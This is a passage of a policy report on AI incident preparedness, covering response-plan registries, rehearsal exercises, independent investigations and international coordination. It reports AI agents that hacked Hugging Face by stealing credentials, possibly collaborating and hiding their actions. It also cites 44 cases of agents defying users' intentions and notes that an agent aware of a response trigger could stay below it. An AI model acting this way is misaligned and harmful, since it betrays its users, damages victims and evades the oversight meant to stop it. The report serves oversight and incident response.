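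The agencies leave at least two subjects to future work. One is a common severity score. Without it, two developers may grade the same event differently, and an agency that receives both reports will struggle to compare them. Another is how to test the defences of critical systems by using AI systems to attack them. Until that is settled, the agencies advise using AI attackers only where an agent that strays outside the test could not harm such systems. NIST also plans to update its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents.

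### A registry of response plans

The guidance asks each developer for a control policy, which lays out its intended response to defined scenarios. A developer can write a good one and still not know what its cloud provider would do in the same emergency. To close this gap, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
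2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if this, then we will do that" plans. Each plan gives the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. The panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Filers would also explain how they get from a signal to a decision, because two organisations with the same trigger may weigh it differently. Filers with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A filer might also post a bond and lose it if it fails to act when its trigger is met.

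Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Mengesha attributes this to each player's doubt that the others would contribute. A registry could reduce that doubt but would not show where the threshold is, so the experiments are only indirect evidence for a registry.

An invented case shows what the comparison could find. A hospital group uses a developer's AI agents to sort patients' messages by urgency. The agents run in the group's account at a cloud provider. At 2:00 am the developer confirms that they are stealing passwords. The three organisations have filed these plans:

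| Filer | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agents steal credentials | Report the attack to the cloud provider at once, and copy the agents' records within 4 hours to see what they took |
| Cloud provider | A developer reports an attack from a customer's machines | Suspend the customer's account within 10 minutes, and erase its temporary machines an hour later |
| Hospital group | The agents stop working | Switch to a backup program within 5 minutes, or have staff sort messages by hand within 3 hours if the backup fails |

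By 2:10 the provider has suspended the account. This stops the agents, but also the hospital group's backup program, which runs in the same account. Nobody sorts urgent messages until 5:10. At 3:10 the provider erases the machines and the agents' records, nearly three hours before the developer's deadline for copying the records. If the developer has not finished copying them by 3:10, it may never learn which passwords the agents took.

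Each plan is reasonable on its own, and both conflicts are easy to fix. The provider could isolate only the agents' machines and keep the records for a week, and the hospital group could move its backup to another provider. But a reviewer who saw only triggers, actions and resources might miss the conflicts, because they come from things the filers took for granted. So filers should also list what their plans depend on.

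The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of filers. Twenty filers make 190 pairs, so ten scenarios produce 1,900 pairs of plans to compare. The plans would need a standard format so that software could do the first check.

One objection is the burden on companies, which have to write the plans, keep the measurements behind their triggers up to date, and give up some freedom by committing themselves in advance. Mengesha replies that a useful registry needs only some scenarios, participants willing to file plans, a body to review the plans, and regular discussion exercises. That would be cheap enough for a trial. The larger expense is the standby staff and equipment that good plans promise, and a small registry would not pay for them.

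Companies also have reasons to keep their plans secret. An attacker or AI agent that knows a plan's trigger can stay below it. Mengesha would publish the scenarios and restrict who may read the plans, but a collection of everyone's emergency plans would be a target for hackers. Companies can reduce the risk by leaving the exact trigger out of the plans they file. The hospital group needs to know that the provider may suspend its account within ten minutes, but it doesn't need to know which network signal would cause this.

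The most serious objection is that organisations will file plans they cannot or will not carry out. Mengesha concedes this and adds that filed plans could give everyone false confidence. A bond gives a company a reason to act, but it may also push the company to shut down a service over an alarm its staff know is false. A fairer rule would let the company keep its money if it recorded a good reason for not acting at the time.

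Mengesha replies more broadly that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need time to learn. This is persuasive if filers treat one another's plans as forecasts. If the hospital group cancels its night staff because a provider has promised something it never rehearsed, the registry has made the group less safe. Rehearsing the plans together would show whether this is likely to happen.

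### How other sectors rehearse

GridEx is the largest exercise of its kind for North America's electricity industry. NERC, the grid's standards body, has run it every two years since 2011. Participation grew from about 75 organisations in the first exercise to more than 500, with over 7,000 people, by 2019.

The main part lasts two days. Organisers send participants a series of messages describing a fictional cyber and physical attack on the grid, and staff respond from their usual workplaces without touching live equipment. Each company can adapt the scenario to its own network. Executives and senior officials separately discuss the decisions that would reach them, such as how the government would issue emergency orders to utilities. NERC then publishes general lessons, while companies keep their own results private, which makes it easier for them to admit mistakes.

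GridEx has led to at least one lasting change. After the 2015 exercise, the industry set up a programme through which utilities lend one another cybersecurity experts in an emergency. Utilities had long lent repair crews after storms but had no equivalent for cyberattacks. AI developers could copy the programme, although unlike most electric utilities they compete directly with one another. The North American grid has not faced an attack like the one in the scenarios, so nobody knows how much better the participants would do because of the exercises.

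Two recent commentaries recommend more exercises for government. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues that completing an assessment cannot show whether defences and response procedures will work together, and suggests shared criteria for judging exercises. *Train as you fight* (2026) calls for realistic, military-style exercises to expose blind spots. Both make a reasonable case that exercises find faults, which is easier to show than that they improve the response to real emergencies.

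Studies of that effect are scarce. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health-emergency exercises in 2017 and found mostly evidence about what participants learned and how ready they felt. Real emergencies provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Boston's hospitals and emergency services had rehearsed mass-casualty attacks for years before the marathon bombing of April 2013. Three people died at the scene, and every injured person who reached a hospital survived. Rehearsal probably helped, but so did the medical staff already at the finish line and the city's several major trauma centres.

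Exercises do not always improve the response to a real crisis. In May 2016, emergency services in Manchester rehearsed a terrorist attack, and the police duty officer in charge of the initial response was too overloaded to keep the other services informed. A year later, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena. The duty officer was again overloaded and did not tell the fire and ambulance services about a key decision. Firefighters reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The public inquiry found that the police had not learned the lesson of the exercise.

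An exercise can reveal the right fault without leading to any change. Someone has to be responsible for repairing each fault by a set date and then running the same test again. Repeating tests also helps to find faults that appear only occasionally. If a company's chain of emergency calls breaks down one time in five, a single drill has a 20 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while twelve monthly drills have a 93 per cent chance of revealing it at least once.

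### AI exercises

CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia to look for ways to share information and assess their response procedures. CISA held a second exercise that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook based on both exercises, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cybersecurity incidents and how CISA may use it.

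The first exercise dealt with threats to the security of AI systems, the systems they support and the data on them. That scope covers an outsider who tampers with a model, but it does not fit the events of July 2026 well, because the intruders were AI agents.

The fullest public account of an AI crisis exercise comes from RAND's discussions of an attack by an unknown party. The *IQT AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Managers can learn which questions to ask from an hour of role-play, but it cannot show whether an alert would reach them or whether stopping the system would work. Participants at NIST's large workshop in May 2026 discussed incident management but did not rehearse it.

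The public record therefore contains several discussions but very little about how long a real team took to act. A developer could fill this gap with a modest test. On an unannounced night, a harmless agent in a sealed environment creates an administrator account. Observers record when the alert sounds, when a person understands it, when someone decides to stop the agent and when it stops, which gives all four terms of the response delay. They then ask the team to reach a cloud provider and a pretend victim. Publishing the times, without the technical details, would let other developers compare their own.

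### Investigating an incident afterwards

Investigators learn most from real incidents if they can obtain the evidence and publish what they find. In US aviation, the law gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both powers. The board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and its staff can enter an accident site, examine records and equipment, and subpoena evidence. Technical experts from airlines and manufacturers work under its direction, but the board alone decides the probable cause. Courts may not use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The board cannot order changes, so its influence depends on publishing recommendations that regulators must answer.

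METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack under very different terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to these terms on 29 July, and Wijk and colleagues describe them in their report.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions about 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose |
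| Evidence | Wreckage, records, recordings and witnesses | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | Often a year or more | Three people, six days on site |
| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

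Before the agreement, METR had asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists its requests: running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR also wanted developers to retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower first one could provide basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was roughly that narrower investigation, and no full one has followed.

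Critics argue that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, could remove material, and can decline to invite the same people next time. They say the company gets credit for openness even though the agreement leaves out the hardest questions. They also object to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Others quoted by Johnson ask why developers turn to a few little-known non-profits instead of established incident-response firms.

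The investigators took no payment, although OpenAI supplied computing that they value at about $400,000. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One such note concerns how the main model was trained. OpenAI had planned for two days on site and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They say they could not have covered so much material in the time without an AI model, and they describe its errors at length. They say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

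One of the investigators later described the attack, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, as a major warning shot that might be the last, which does not sound like someone protecting OpenAI's reputation. This does not settle the objection, because even honest investigators can answer only the questions they are allowed to ask. The redaction statement has the same limit, since OpenAI had no need to redact findings about its safeguards if nobody was permitted to look for them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the investigators' 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day. The investigators had not seen or checked OpenAI's report.

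Using established security firms, as suggested, would not fix this. These firms usually work for the company that was attacked, under a confidentiality agreement, and few know how to study why an AI agent behaved as it did. A better team would combine expertise in security and AI behavior and answer to someone other than the developer.

Several proposals would create such a body. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called for a federal investigative agency in early September. Later that month, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at AI companies, according to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). Another bill, with support from both parties, followed in November, as DiMolfetta reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

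The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, and the board's 2024 report severely criticized Microsoft's security. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks. A board for AI would need its access to evidence and its members' terms set in law.

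It would also need to work faster than an aviation board, since a developer may replace a model several times in a year. The board could follow international aviation rules, under which investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days, usually limited to facts, and the full analysis later. It should also be able to order a developer to preserve the model and let investigators run it in a sealed environment. Few incidents would need this much effort. A METR report published in May 2026 documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions. If each needed as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation, the total cost would be about $18 million, but most were probably far simpler.

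### Preparing across borders

Neither an investigation board nor a registry can compel a developer in another country. China has added AI to an emergency system it built for other disasters. Its national plan sorts emergencies into four grades of severity, and the grade helps determine which level of government takes charge. For AI emergencies, this settles some questions of authority that remain open in the United States. On paper, reporting is also fast. Under rules in force since November 2025, most Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. California allows 15 days for most critical AI incidents.

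The Chinese deadlines depend on an incident's grade, which is based largely on damage, such as how many people lose a service or have their data exposed, so an agent that escapes from a test but has not yet harmed anyone may fall below the reporting level. A formal system also does not guarantee that information is shared. China had an online network for reporting infectious diseases in 2019, but WHO still first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from published information. Most importantly, the rules are domestic and do not oblige China to warn a foreign company attacked by a Chinese developer's agent.

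Mengesha considers a single global arrangement unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and suggests starting with domestic registries or pairs of friendly countries, such as the United States and Britain. Their procedures would have to be compatible but not identical. The nuclear industry's international event scale, for example, lets officials in different countries describe an accident's severity in the same terms without first comparing their laws.

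The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for this than a group of allies. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree, so the disclosure commitment may end up very general.

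To help responders, the commitment would have to state who reports, to whom, how soon, and whether a near-miss counts. Governments have agreed on such terms quickly before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September they had adopted a convention requiring a country to notify other countries if a release of radiation could affect them. It helped that radiation is easy to measure and that the accident had already frightened people. For AI, governments could begin without waiting for the compact, by drawing up a list of duty officers who answer at any hour and a one-page form for urgent warnings.
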